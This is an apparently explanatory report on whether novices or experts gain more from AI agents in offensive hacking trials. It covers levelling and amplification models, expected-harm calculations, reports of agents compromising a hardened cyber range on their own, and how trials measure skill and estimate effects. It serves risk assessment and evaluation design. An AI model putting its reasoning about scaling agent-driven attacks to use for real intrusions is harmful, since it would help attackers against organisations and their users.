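# How operator skill changes what AI agents add in offensive cyber trials

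## What it means for skill to change the effect of an AI agent

Offensive cyber work means breaking into computer systems. Criminals and spies do it for gain, and security professionals do it with the owner's permission to find weak points before attackers do. AI systems can now do much of this work, and their users range from beginners to experienced specialists. Do beginners or specialists gain more from using the same AI system?

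Novices might gain more from an AI agent because they have the most room to improve, but experts might gain more because they can give better instructions and are more likely to notice when the system has gone wrong. Formal models can produce either pattern, depending on what they assume about the task, so the question needs data. As recently as May 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) described a significant gap in knowledge about how the risk from AI-enabled hacking divides among attackers of different skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had commissioned the study from researchers at RAND, a research institute, to help fill that gap.

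### Operators, agents and uplift

The operator is the person who directs an AI system during a hacking task. With a chatbot assistant, the operator carries out every step and the system only answers questions and suggests what to do. An agent plans and runs commands itself, reads the results and picks the next move, with varying amounts of human direction. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a report from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a spying operation in which an agent worked with little human direction. The operator set the strategy and directed the final removal of stolen data, and the agent handled most of the tactics in between.

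This difference changes which skills an operator needs. Someone using a chatbot assistant needs enough domain skill, meaning knowledge and practice of hacking, to carry out its advice. Someone using an agent may need less domain skill, but still has to choose a sensible goal, supply context and check the output, which together make up AI-use skill. A person can have plenty of one skill and little of the other.

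Uplift is the change in an operator's results that AI access causes, compared with working without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives much the same definition, and adds that safety researchers mostly ask whether the added capability creates danger, while researchers on human performance use the word neutrally. Better results could mean finishing more tasks, finishing the same tasks faster, or getting further before giving up, and these measures may not agree. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a paper from another field, calls the notion of uplift "not well defined" and recommends several measurements at key points along a task instead of a single assessment at the end.

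That advice suits hacking, which usually takes several steps. Researchers often test people and AI systems on capture the flag (CTF) exercises, in which solvers prove success by finding a hidden string. A CTF task may cover one step or several. A real intrusion typically requires an attack chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) computes the chance of completing a chain by multiplying the chances of each step succeeding, given that the earlier ones did. Four steps at 90% each give a 66% chance of completing the chain. If one of the four is at 10% instead, the chance drops to about 7%. An AI system can therefore help a novice greatly with most of an attack and still leave the novice unlikely to finish it.

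### Levelling and amplification

Statisticians use the word moderator for a characteristic with which the size of an effect varies. Here the effect is uplift and the moderator is the operator's skill. The skill gradient describes how uplift changes as skill rises. The success rates in this table are invented:

| Pattern | Novice: without AI → with AI | Expert: without AI → with AI | Uplift in percentage points | Gap between expert and novice |
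|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling | 10% → 40% | 60% → 70% | novice 30, expert 10 | shrinks from 50 to 30 |
| Amplification | 10% → 15% | 60% → 85% | novice 5, expert 25 | grows from 50 to 70 |
| No gradient | 10% → 30% | 60% → 80% | novice 20, expert 20 | stays at 50 |

Levelling is a negative gradient, meaning that novices gain more than experts and the gap between them narrows. Amplification is a positive gradient, where experts gain more and the gap widens. If the AI system helps everyone by the same amount, skill doesn't moderate its effect, even though skill still strongly affects the result.

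Each row requires four numbers, and a study missing any of them cannot establish how skill changes the effect of AI. A trial with only novices can show that AI helps them, but not that it helps them more than it helps experts. A contest in which everyone has AI can show that experts win, but experts win in all three rows, so that result cannot distinguish between them.

### Who gains, who performs best, and whether the operator matters

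People who argue about novices and experts are often answering different questions. Some are considering who gains most from AI, and others who performs best with it. In the levelling row, the novice gains three times as much as the expert but remains far behind.

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) graded the uplift it expected AI to give three groups of attackers over the following two years. For phishing and similar deception, it expected "significant uplift (from low base)" for less-skilled criminals and activists, and less uplift for states and organised crime, though it judged the most capable states best placed to use AI in advanced operations. For lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network, it expected minimal uplift for states and organised crime and none for the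 less-skilled group. The group that gains most may therefore change from one stage of an attack to another, even with the same attackers and the same generation of AI.

Determining whether the operator still matters requires a different comparison. Unaided success is the probability that an operator completes a task without AI. Agent-alone success is the probability that the agent completes it without skilled human direction. In the invented example, suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time whoever starts it. The novice rises from 10% to 90% and the expert from 60% to 90%. Measured uplift is 80 points for the novice and 30 for the expert, a steeper levelling than any in the table, yet neither person has contributed anything beyond starting the agent. The gradient here reflects only the difference in their unaided success. A tool that teaches novices and a tool that replaces everybody can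 both produce levelling, so the gradient alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Until recently the replacement case seemed unlikely for serious attacks. In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would need to remain involved. That judgement now looks doubtful. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI has reported that two OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated company network on their own. The NCSC's own post of 1 December 2026 is titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

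An agent that can succeed alone may still succeed more often with a good operator. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, argues that all AI systems do better in skilled hands but can increasingly act with minimal prompting. If that is right, it would be useful to know how much a skilled operator adds, and on which tasks.

### From the skill gradient to the number and severity of attacks

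If novices gain most (levelling), more people can carry out successful attacks. If experts gain most (amplification), the number of capable attackers may hardly grow, but the strongest can reach targets that were beyond them.

Levelling and amplification can be compared by the expected harm each adds. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts in a year by the probability of success and the harm from each success, then take the difference between the results with and without AI. Using the invented table, with 1,000 novices and 20 experts who each make one attempt a year, levelling adds 300 successful novice attacks and 2 successful expert attacks, while amplification adds 50 and 5. If every success does the same damage, levelling adds much more harm. But experts tend to go after bigger targets. If an expert's success does 100 times the damage of a novice's, levelling adds 500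 units of harm and amplification adds 550. The two add equal harm when an expert's success does about 83 times the damage. Which pattern is more dangerous therefore depends on the size of each group and its choice of victims, not only on the sign of the gradient.

The example also assumes a fixed number of attackers, which AI may well change. The Schneier essay recalls the "script kiddies", people who knew little about computers but attacked them with tools that others had written. As those tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. The essay also warns that, because long training tends to instil professional norms, people who gain the ability without the training may never acquire those norms. One reader replied under the Schneier on Security post that the number of attackers doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one such attacker stops them all. This argument has some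 force when the newcomers all use the same tool against the same well-defended target, but it is much less convincing for the many organisations that nobody has yet bothered to attack.

The most detailed attempt to keep these effects apart is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025. They built nine models of particular kinds of attack and estimated four factors separately in each:

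- the number of attackers
- the attempts each attacker makes in a year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

According to a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the separation is meant to capture the different ways AI affects risk. Murray and colleagues derive two ratios from the four factors. "Volume uplift" is the ratio of total attempts with AI to total attempts without it, and "efficacy uplift" is the same ratio for the probability of success. They also look for "target uplift", signs that attackers can move on to larger and better-defended victims.

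Switching from percentage points to ratios can turn one pattern into the other, even when the data are the same. In the invented table, the novice's success rate grows by a larger factor than the expert's in all three rows, including the amplification row (1.5 times against about 1.4).

Murray and colleagues grade attackers from OC1, amateurs, to OC5, the most capable states. For the AI systems of late 2025, their models put expected harm above the no-AI baseline in seven of nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase, but they otherwise found no clear relation between an attacker's level and the change in harm, and none of the four factors dominated across the scenarios. Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. They attribute this partly to an expectation that AI tools would hinder attackers and partly to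 how their estimators handled uncertainty, so these decreases are weak evidence that AI makes strong attackers less effective.

These results don't establish how uplift changes with skill. The amateurs in the models send phishing messages, the OC5 attackers conduct espionage, and no two scenarios have attackers of different levels carry out the same attack on the same kind of target. A difference in uplift between OC1 and OC5 could just as easily come from the task as from the attacker. The levels also reflect money and organisation as well as skill.

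The numbers are judgements. Nine human experts estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Language models playing the part of experts estimated them for the other scenarios, and one human expert checked the results. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. That may be only because a probability cannot exceed 1, but it means that the number of attackers, through which levelling would do much of its harm, is among the least certain factors. The paper advises against using the exact figures for decisions. AI systems have also improved since the exercise, which assumed a "state of the art" that could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of CTF exercises. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues were listing the top score at about 93%. Separating the factors is still useful because it shows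 which of them a skill gradient would have to inform before anyone could use it to draw conclusions about risk.

The separation also shows that levelling doesn't correspond exactly to more attacks, or amplification to more severe ones. The security company Irregular describes "attacker scarcity" in *Offense at Scale*. A 50-person software firm faces little risk of an expert intrusion because experts have more valuable targets, rather than because it has good defences. If AI saves experts time, they can also attack less valuable targets, and amplification then raises the number of attacks as well as their severity. Skilled groups can also package and sell what they build, as the NCSC expected in 2024, so that novices later benefit from experts' gains.

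These routes are hard to tell apart from outside. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency says the agent software involved is fast, thorough and cheap, and that none of the weaknesses it exploits are new. This looks like growth in number more than in sophistication, which could come from many new attackers or from the same attackers working faster.

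### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomised trial comes closest to measuring how uplift varies with skill. Researchers randomly choose which participants get AI, and if they recruit people at several skill levels, they can compare the uplift at each. However, the participants are volunteers attacking practice systems, and trials take so long that the AI models are old when the results appear. Experiments in customer support, consulting and programming make the same comparison and can often use records of how well each worker did before AI arrived. They are weaker evidence here because their tasks, such as handling customer complaints, differ from attacking a defended network.

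Hacking competitions attract experts and let them use tools they know. Entrants usually decide whether and how to use AI, so the teams that rely on it may differ from the others in ways that also affect their scores.

Agent-alone tests measure whether an agent can succeed without a skilled operator. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports one that RAND ran using the challenges from its own human trial. Such tests give direct evidence on whether a task still needs a skilled person, but they can't show what an expert would have added, because no expert took part.

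Reports on real attackers cover factors that experiments leave out, including motive, live victims and the fear of arrest. But they include only attackers whom somebody noticed, and nobody knows what those attackers would have managed without AI.

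## Theory: why skill could lower or raise the gain

AI can give a novice knowledge that an expert already has. A novice who doesn't recognise the software running on a target may give up, but can continue if an AI system identifies it. An expert would recognise the software anyway, so the same answer saves them a few minutes at most.

Experts also have less room to improve. Someone who completes 70% of a set of tasks alone can gain at most 30 percentage points from AI, whereas someone who completes 5% can gain up to 95. This limit depends partly on the choice of tasks, because on harder targets the same expert might complete only 5% alone and could then gain up to 95 points.

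Skill could amplify the gain because experts can use an agent more effectively. They can choose a goal worth pursuing and supply context that the agent would struggle to find, such as how organisations like the target usually arrange their networks. They are also more likely to notice when the agent has misread a result, and they may know what to try next when it gets stuck.

Whether skill raises or lowers the gain from AI depends largely on how the two combine. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) sets out a general model of work that allows for several possibilities. If skill and AI assistance simply add together, more AI contributes the same amount whoever uses it. With diminishing returns and effort held fixed, that amount is worth less to someone who already has a lot of skill. If skill and AI assistance instead contribute the square root of their product,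 a person with no skill gains nothing from AI. Raising AI assistance from 1 to 4 then adds 1 unit for a person with skill 1 and 3 units for a person with skill 9.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish the skill of carrying out an improvement from the skill of spotting one, which they call opportunity judgment. In their simplest model, a worker spots the next improvement with probability γ and stops after failing to spot one, so the expected number of improvements is γ/(1 − γ). That is 1 for a worker who spots the next improvement half the time and 9 for one who spots it 90% of the time. A tool that makes every improvement more valuable by the same amount is therefore worth nine times as much to the worker with better judgment. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that inequality may fall at first, while tools mainly replace the skill of carrying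 out improvements, and rise later as differences in judgment matter more.

This fits an operator who has to find each new lead themselves. It fits current hacking agents less well, because they choose many of their own next moves. Agrawal and colleagues allow that generative AI may supply some of the judgment.

### A simple model of an operator and an agent

The arguments for levelling and amplification both fit into a small model. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It has four ingredients:

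- h(s) is unaided success for an operator with skill s.
- a is agent-alone success.
- i(s) is the probability that the operator spoils a run the agent would have won, for instance by stopping it too early.
- r(s) is the probability that the operator rescues a run the agent would have lost.

The agent would have won a share a of its runs, and the operator leaves 1 − i(s) of those intact. It would have lost the other 1 − a, and the operator saves r(s) of those. Team success is therefore

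T(s) = a(1 − i(s)) + (1 − a)r(s)

and uplift is U(s) = T(s) − h(s). Subtracting the novice's uplift from the expert's gives

U(expert) − U(novice) = a × (fall in i) + (1 − a) × (rise in r) − (rise in h)

where each bracket compares the expert with the novice. The first two terms measure how much better the expert handles the agent, and the third is the expert's head start without AI. If better handling is worth more than the head start, the result is amplification. If it is worth less, the result is levelling, and if the two are equal there is no gradient. For a small change in skill, the gradient is U′(s) = −a·i′(s) + (1 − a)·r′(s) − h′(s), and the same comparison gives its sign.

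| Target | Operator | a | h | i | r | Team success T | Uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Novice | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Easy | Expert | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Hard | Novice | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Hard | Expert | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

AI narrows the expert's lead over the novice on the easy target (levelling) and widens it on the hard one (amplification). Without AI, the expert leads by 65 percentage points on the easy target and only 5 on the hard one. With AI, the lead is 29 points on both. The novice on the easy target gets the largest uplift in the table, but still does worse with AI than the agent would have done alone (0.52 against 0.60).

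*AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) similarly argues that AI evens out performance on routine tasks, but that the gap between experts and novices widens as tasks become more complex. In the model, though, the amplification would disappear if the hard target were so hard that even the expert could rescue nothing, because the expert's uplift would then fall to about zero.

The amplification in the table depends heavily on the expert's 0.3 chance of rescue, which is six times the expert's chance of success alone. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses nearly the same equation without the spoiling term, but a chance of rescue this high is impossible in its model. There, a worker who detects an error by the AI redoes the task independently, so the chance of rescue is the chance of detecting the error times the chance of unaided success, h(s), and cannot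 exceed h(s). With that limit, the expert's uplift on the hard target would be at most 0.045, compared with 0.04 for the novice.

For hacking, their restriction looks too strict. Suppose an intrusion takes four equally hard steps and the expert has a 47% chance at each. Working alone, the expert completes all four about 5% of the time. If an agent finishes three steps before stalling, the expert has a 47% chance of completing the chain, and if it finishes two, the chance is 22%. A rescue rate of 0.3 is therefore possible when the agent leaves usable progress. But an agent may stall on the same steps that people find hard, in which case 0.3 is too high.

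*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that AI may level performance under a time limit and favour experts when time is unlimited. That would make sense here, since an expert needs time to rescue a stalled run and can't do much with ten minutes left.

### When the agent almost always succeeds

As a approaches 1, the operator has almost no lost runs to rescue, and team success approaches 1 − i(s). With the spoiling rates in the table, the novice would succeed 80% of the time and the expert 95%. Skill therefore still affects the results of a nearly perfect agent, as long as novices spoil its runs more often than experts do.

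Skill stops affecting success with the agent when both operators spoil its work at the same rate. The simplest case is that both have learned not to interfere with the agent. They then succeed almost every time, and uplift approaches 1 − h(s), the replacement case described earlier.

If a rises to 1 on the hard target and nothing else changes, uplift is 0.80 for the novice and 0.90 for the expert. Amplification remains even though rescue no longer plays any part, and it comes entirely from the novice spoiling good runs. Without any spoiling, uplift would be 1.00 for the novice and 0.95 for the expert, a slight levelling.

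An operator improves on the agent only while (1 − a)r is larger than a·i, which means a must be below r/(r + i). On the easy target, this threshold is about 92% for the expert and 33% for the novice. Above it, the operator would do better to start the agent and not intervene. Tests of agents without skilled direction can measure a, but only for the targets tested. An agent that succeeds in nearly every run against one kind of network may succeed in very few against another, where a skilled operator could still make a large difference.

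### Giving advice and working autonomously

T(s) describes a single run, so it leaves out what an expert might gain by supervising many agents at once. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models an economy in which people differ in knowledge and face problems of unknown difficulty. Someone who can't solve a problem can ask a more knowledgeable person, but this takes the helper's time. The less knowledgeable therefore do routine work, and the most knowledgeable specialise in problems that others couldn't solve.

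Ide and Talamàs then introduce two kinds of AI. Non-autonomous AI can only give advice, much like a chatbot. It benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because they get cheap help with hard problems and the AI doesn't compete with them for routine work. Autonomous AI can also do the routine work. It mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can hand that work to the AI and use their expertise on the problems it fails to solve.

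When autonomous AI is weak, the least knowledgeable people lose. They compete with it for work, and the best human helpers stop helping them and supervise the AI instead. When the AI is strong enough, the least and most knowledgeable people gain, while those whose knowledge matches the AI's always lose. If AI can solve every problem, even the most knowledgeable people lose.

These results are about wages, and much of the reasoning doesn't apply to hacking. A criminal group that hires beginners for routine work might replace them with agents. But a novice who attacks alone has no wage to lose and no human helper who might leave, so there is no reason to expect autonomous agents to reduce that person's chances of success.

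The model's calculation of how many agents one expert can support does carry over. That number is 1 divided by the product of the agents' failure rate and the time each request for help takes. Ide and Talamàs illustrate their results with a request that takes half as long as a full attempt. In that case, an expert can support about 3.5 agents that solve 42.5% of problems, or about 13 that solve 85%. Autonomous agents could thus greatly increase the number of attacks an expert can run, even where uplift per attempt shows levelling. An experiment that gives each person one agent and one target would not measure this gain.

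### Which steps are left for the operator

Agents also change what the person still has to do. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) treat a job as a bundle of tasks that need different levels of expertise. They assume that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, that each worker must do every task machines don't do, and that a worker who can't do one of those tasks produces nothing. Automating the hardest tasks lets less expert people enter the job, while automating the easy ones leaves a job that fewer people can do.

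Two American occupations show both outcomes. Computers took over many routine tasks from accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks mostly lost simpler work, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018 their average real wage rose from about $13 to $18 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks mostly lost their more expert tasks. Their average wage fell from about $14 to $12, and their number grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

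The assumption that one missing task ruins the whole output oversimplifies most office jobs, but it fits an attack chain rather well. A novice left with only the hardest step will probably still fail, as in the earlier four-step example. If the agent completes that step and leaves three easy ones, the novice succeeds. The number of steps an agent can do is therefore a poor guide to who benefits, unless we also know which steps it can't do.

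Autor and Thompson assume that expertise forms a single ladder, which fits hacking less well. One hacker may know web applications and another industrial equipment, with neither able to do everything the other can. Attackers can also buy a missing step from someone else, whereas workers in the model must do all their remaining tasks themselves. Both differences make the barrier less absolute than the model implies.

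### Knowing when to overrule the AI

In the invented numbers, the expert has a lower spoiling rate than the novice. That is plausible, but a skilled hacker may still have poor judgement about when to trust an AI system. If the expert spoiled runs on the easy target as often as the novice, the expert's uplift there would fall from 0.11 to 0.02.

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured people's skill separately from their calibration, meaning how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. A calibrated person who feels 75% sure is right about 75% of the time. The researchers asked 732 people recruited online to look at 160 photographs and estimate the probability that each person pictured was over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI system's estimate for half of the photographs. Everyone judged the other half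 alone, and the researchers used those answers to measure each participant's unaided skill and calibration.

Accuracy was 65.5% in the group without the AI and 6.9 percentage points higher in the group with it. The gain was 2.2 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of ability, which is a levelling effect. Among people of equal ability, however, it was 1.4 points larger for each additional standard deviation of calibration. People with low ability who knew their ability was low gained the most, at nearly 10 points.

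The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and 68% of people given its help would have done better by copying its answers. These people lost more by changing its right answers than they gained by correcting its wrong ones. Overconfident people lost more when the AI was right, because they overruled it, and underconfident people lost more when it was wrong.

People with low ability also tended to be poorly calibrated, which limited how much AI narrowed the gap between them and more able people. Caplin and colleagues estimated that AI narrowed the gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted accuracy by 34%, and would have narrowed it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated.

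For hacking, this suggests that novices could gain a lot by knowing when to leave an agent alone, without learning much about hacking. But the participants were guessing people's ages, which takes seconds and needs no training. The researchers also told them that the AI was better than the average person and worse than the best one. An operator usually knows less than that about an agent's chances against a particular target. Watching how people prompt and check agents in hacking competitions is a more direct way to study i(s).

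Professionals can also spoil an AI system's work or fail to correct it. Huang and colleagues fit their model to one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got 44.7% fully right alone, the AI got 36.8%, and the clinician with AI got 39.5% while taking about a third less time. This is only one clinician, but it shows how uplift can be negative for accuracy and positive for speed in the same data. Huang and colleagues argue that trading accuracy for speed can be rational for the worker, who saves effort, and still bad for the employer. A hacker who keeps the proceeds has less reason to make that trade, unless attempts take little effort and there are many other targets.

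### Checking a flag and checking a step

Huang and colleagues describe "verification amplification", in which AI gives an advantage to people who are good at checking its output, while others delegate too much. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI makes work cheaper to carry out, people's capacity to verify it becomes the main limit on growth. How far this applies to hacking depends on what the operator has to verify.

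In a CTF exercise, the operator submits the string and learns at once whether it is correct, so even a complete beginner soon finds out when an agent has wrongly reported success. In Huang and colleagues' equation, this amounts to letting everyone detect every failure without effort. Uplift then becomes a(1 − h), which always falls as unaided success rises, so easy checking of the final result removes one of the main sources of amplification. On the easy target, uplift would be 0.57 for the novice and 0.18 for the expert.

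An AI agent also lets a novice replace skill with repetition. An agent that captures the flag in 5% of its runs would succeed at least once in 20 runs about 64% of the time, if the runs were independent. Often they won't be, because an agent that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail in the same way every time. Repeating the run then helps much less than having an operator who can identify what is missing.

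Intermediate steps have no flag, so if an agent wrongly concludes that part of a system isn't worth further attention, nothing reveals the mistake. A novice sees only that no flag has appeared and can't tell which of the agent's many conclusions to question. An expert reading the same record may find the mistake and send the agent back to that point. An easily checked flag therefore does little to reduce the expert's advantage in rescuing stalled runs, and that advantage matters most on long tasks where the agent usually fails.

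Attackers get less reliable feedback and fewer retries in a real intrusion than in a CTF exercise. An attacker who has copied a set of files may not know whether they are genuine or whether the defenders are watching. A failed attempt can also alert the defenders and spoil the next one, so a novice can't count on 20 independent tries. A CTF trial may therefore show more levelling between novices and experts than the same operators and agents would produce against a real network.

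## Measuring skill and estimating effects that vary with it

To find out how uplift changes with skill, researchers have to score each participant's skill and then compare people with and without AI who have the same score. Mistakes in either step can hide a real relationship between skill and uplift or produce a false one.

### Measuring hacking skill

The easiest way to measure skill is to ask people how good they are, but a student and a professional may both answer "intermediate" and mean very different things. People with little ability may also judge it poorly, as in Caplin and colleagues' age-guessing experiment.

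Job titles and years of experience are easier to check, but they show what someone does for a living rather than how well they do it. A penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with permission, may specialise in a kind of system that the trial doesn't use, and a security manager may not have attacked a system for ten years.

Competition ratings, such as the user tiers on the training platform Hack The Box, reflect actual hacking. But they also depend on how much free time people have, and they leave out skilled people who don't compete. Where players can use AI, their ratings partly reflect the AI's ability and are a poor guide to what the players can do alone.

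A scored pre-test comes closest to measuring unaided success. Everyone attempts the same tasks before the trial, without AI and preferably under supervision. This takes hours of participants' time, and a short test is still noisy. Someone with an even chance of solving each of ten tasks has about an 11% chance of solving at most two or at least eight, and so looking like a beginner or an expert by luck. The tasks should also require the same kind of hacking as the trial. Job titles and ratings remain useful for recruitment, because researchers must find experts before testing them.

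### Separating hacking skill from skill with AI

A hacking pre-test doesn't measure how well someone instructs an AI system or checks its work. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) examined whether solving problems alone and solving them with AI are different skills, using results from 667 people who worked on reasoning problems with and without an AI chatbot.

They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the simplest version,

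P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a person whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Researchers can therefore compare people fairly even if some got harder questions. Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI.

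Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that estimating a separate ability for each kind of result, instead of one ability for both, improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 50.9, about five times its standard error. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or thinks, predicted κ but not θ.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that people with lower solo ability gained most from AI, which narrowed the gap, although people with higher ability still performed best. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23.

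However, κ isn't a pure measure of AI-use skill, because someone who already knows the answer will usually do well with AI too. To isolate AI-use skill, researchers would have to compare κ among people with the same θ. Riedl and Rosas also argue that people with no theory of mind get no benefit from AI, but they estimate that benefit at −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. This interval is compatible with a sizeable gain or loss.

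A hacking trial should measure both skills beforehand. Participants could take one test of hacking without AI and another in which they direct an agent on unrelated practice tasks. Reasoning questions would probably be a poor substitute for the second test, because directing an agent for several hours involves decisions that answering a single question doesn't, such as when to stop a run. Jiang (2026) warns in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that item response models can mislead when there are few test-takers or their abilities don't follow a bell curve. The test-takers in that study are AI models, but a trial that recruits 40 beginners and 15 experts would have both problems.

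Researchers who run uplift trials worry about AI-use skill, which they often call AI literacy. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of these researchers in the summer of 2025. One, at an AI company, expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

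Paskov and colleagues list uneven AI literacy as a threat both to generalising from a trial and to the causal estimate itself. For average uplift, random assignment reduces the second threat by spreading AI-use skill evenly between the groups, apart from chance, but it does not protect estimates of how uplift varies with hacking skill. If experienced hackers also tend to be experienced with AI, and a trial measures only hacking skill, gains from knowing how to use AI will appear to come from hacking skill.

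The practitioners suggested screening people for AI literacy, balancing the groups on it, training everyone beforehand or adjusting for it in the analysis. Screening and training change what the trial estimates. A trial that excludes people new to AI measures uplift for practised users, and one that starts with a lesson measures uplift for people who have had that lesson. Either may be a reasonable choice, but many real novices will have had no such practice or training.

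### Noise in the skill score

Reliability is the share of the variation in test scores that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.6, 40% of the variation comes from noise, such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep.

This noise makes a real gradient, whether positive or negative, look flatter, which statisticians call attenuation. People with very high scores are partly skilled and partly lucky, so their true skill is on average closer to the middle than their scores suggest. At a reliability of 0.6, two groups whose scores differ by one point differ by only 0.6 points in true skill. If uplift falls by 10 percentage points for each point of true skill, it differs by only 6 percentage points between the two groups, and researchers estimate a slope of about −6 instead of −10.

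Researchers who know the test's reliability can divide the estimated slope by it and recover −10. But the margin of error must be divided too, so −6 ± 5 becomes −10 ± 8.3, and the evidence that the slope differs from zero is no stronger than before. A longer test does help, because it raises reliability. Under the usual formula for adding tasks of the same quality, doubling the test's length raises reliability from 0.6 to 0.75, and tripling it raises reliability to about 0.82.

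Noise causes another problem when an analysis includes both hacking skill and AI-use skill. If the hacking score is noisy and the two skills are correlated, the estimated effect of AI-use skill includes part of the effect of hacking skill. A trial with a poor hacking test and a good AI-use test could therefore exaggerate the importance of AI-use skill.

### Estimating uplift at each level of skill

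Let Y(1) be the result a person would get with AI and Y(0) the result the same person would get without it. The average uplift among people with skill s is

τ(s) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | skill = s]

where E means the average. This is a conditional average treatment effect, and the skill gradient describes how it changes as s rises. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, use the same definition for any set of personal characteristics.

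Nobody can attempt the same task for the first time both with and without AI. But if researchers assign AI at random, people with skill s who get it should resemble people with skill s who don't, and the difference between their average results estimates τ(s). With few people at each score, researchers usually fit a line through all the data:

Y = b0 + b1·AI + b2·skill + b3·AI×skill

AI is 1 for participants who have it and 0 for the rest. Shifting the skill score so that its average is zero makes the coefficients easier to interpret. Then b0 is the result without AI for a person of average skill, b1 is that person's uplift, and b2 is how much each point of skill adds to the result without AI. Uplift at skill s is b1 + b3·s, so b3 is the skill gradient. A negative b3 means levelling and a positive one means amplification.

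Suppose b0 is 40, b1 is 15, b2 is 12 and b3 is −5. Someone two points below average in skill rises from 16 to 41 with AI, and someone two points above average rises from 64 to 69. The gap between them shrinks from 48 to 28.

A straight line can miss a curved relationship between skill and uplift. If people in the middle gain most, because beginners can't follow what the agent is doing and experts don't need it, b3 may be close to zero even though uplift depends heavily on skill. Plotting uplift for three or four skill bands is a simple check, although each band will contain few people.

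#### How many people it takes

Trials usually estimate b3 much less precisely than they should, given its importance. In the table, half of the participants get AI, results vary around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 25 points, and skill is measured in standard deviations. These assumptions are invented but plausible for a score out of 100.

| Participants | Standard error of b3 | 95% margin of error | Slope that the trial would detect 80% of the time |
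|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | ±14 | 20 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±10 | 14 |
| 200 | 3.5 | ±7 | 10 |
| 800 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 5 |

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. On these assumptions, a study of the median size would miss most gradients smaller than about 13 points per standard deviation of skill. A noisy pre-test makes gradients harder to detect. If its reliability is 0.6, a trial needs about two-thirds more participants to detect the same true gradient. Finding no significant gradient in a trial of 100 people is therefore weak evidence that skill doesn't matter.

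The mix of novices and experts also affects precision. With 90 novices and 10 experts, the standard error of the difference between their uplifts would be about 17 points. With 50 of each, it would be 10. Experts are harder to find and cost more, so a trial can easily recruit many people but too few experts to estimate the gradient precisely.

#### Randomising within levels of skill

Simple random assignment can also split a small number of experts unevenly. If a coin toss assigns each of 12 experts to one of two groups, there is about a 15% chance that at least nine end up in the same group. Researchers can avoid this by sorting participants into strata, or bands, by pre-test score and giving AI to a random half of each.

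Researchers can also stratify participants by AI-use skill, but the strata soon become small. With three levels of hacking skill and two of AI-use skill, a trial of 60 people has six strata with an average of ten people in each. Experienced hackers who have hardly used AI may be so rare that their stratum is almost empty.

#### What b3 does not measure

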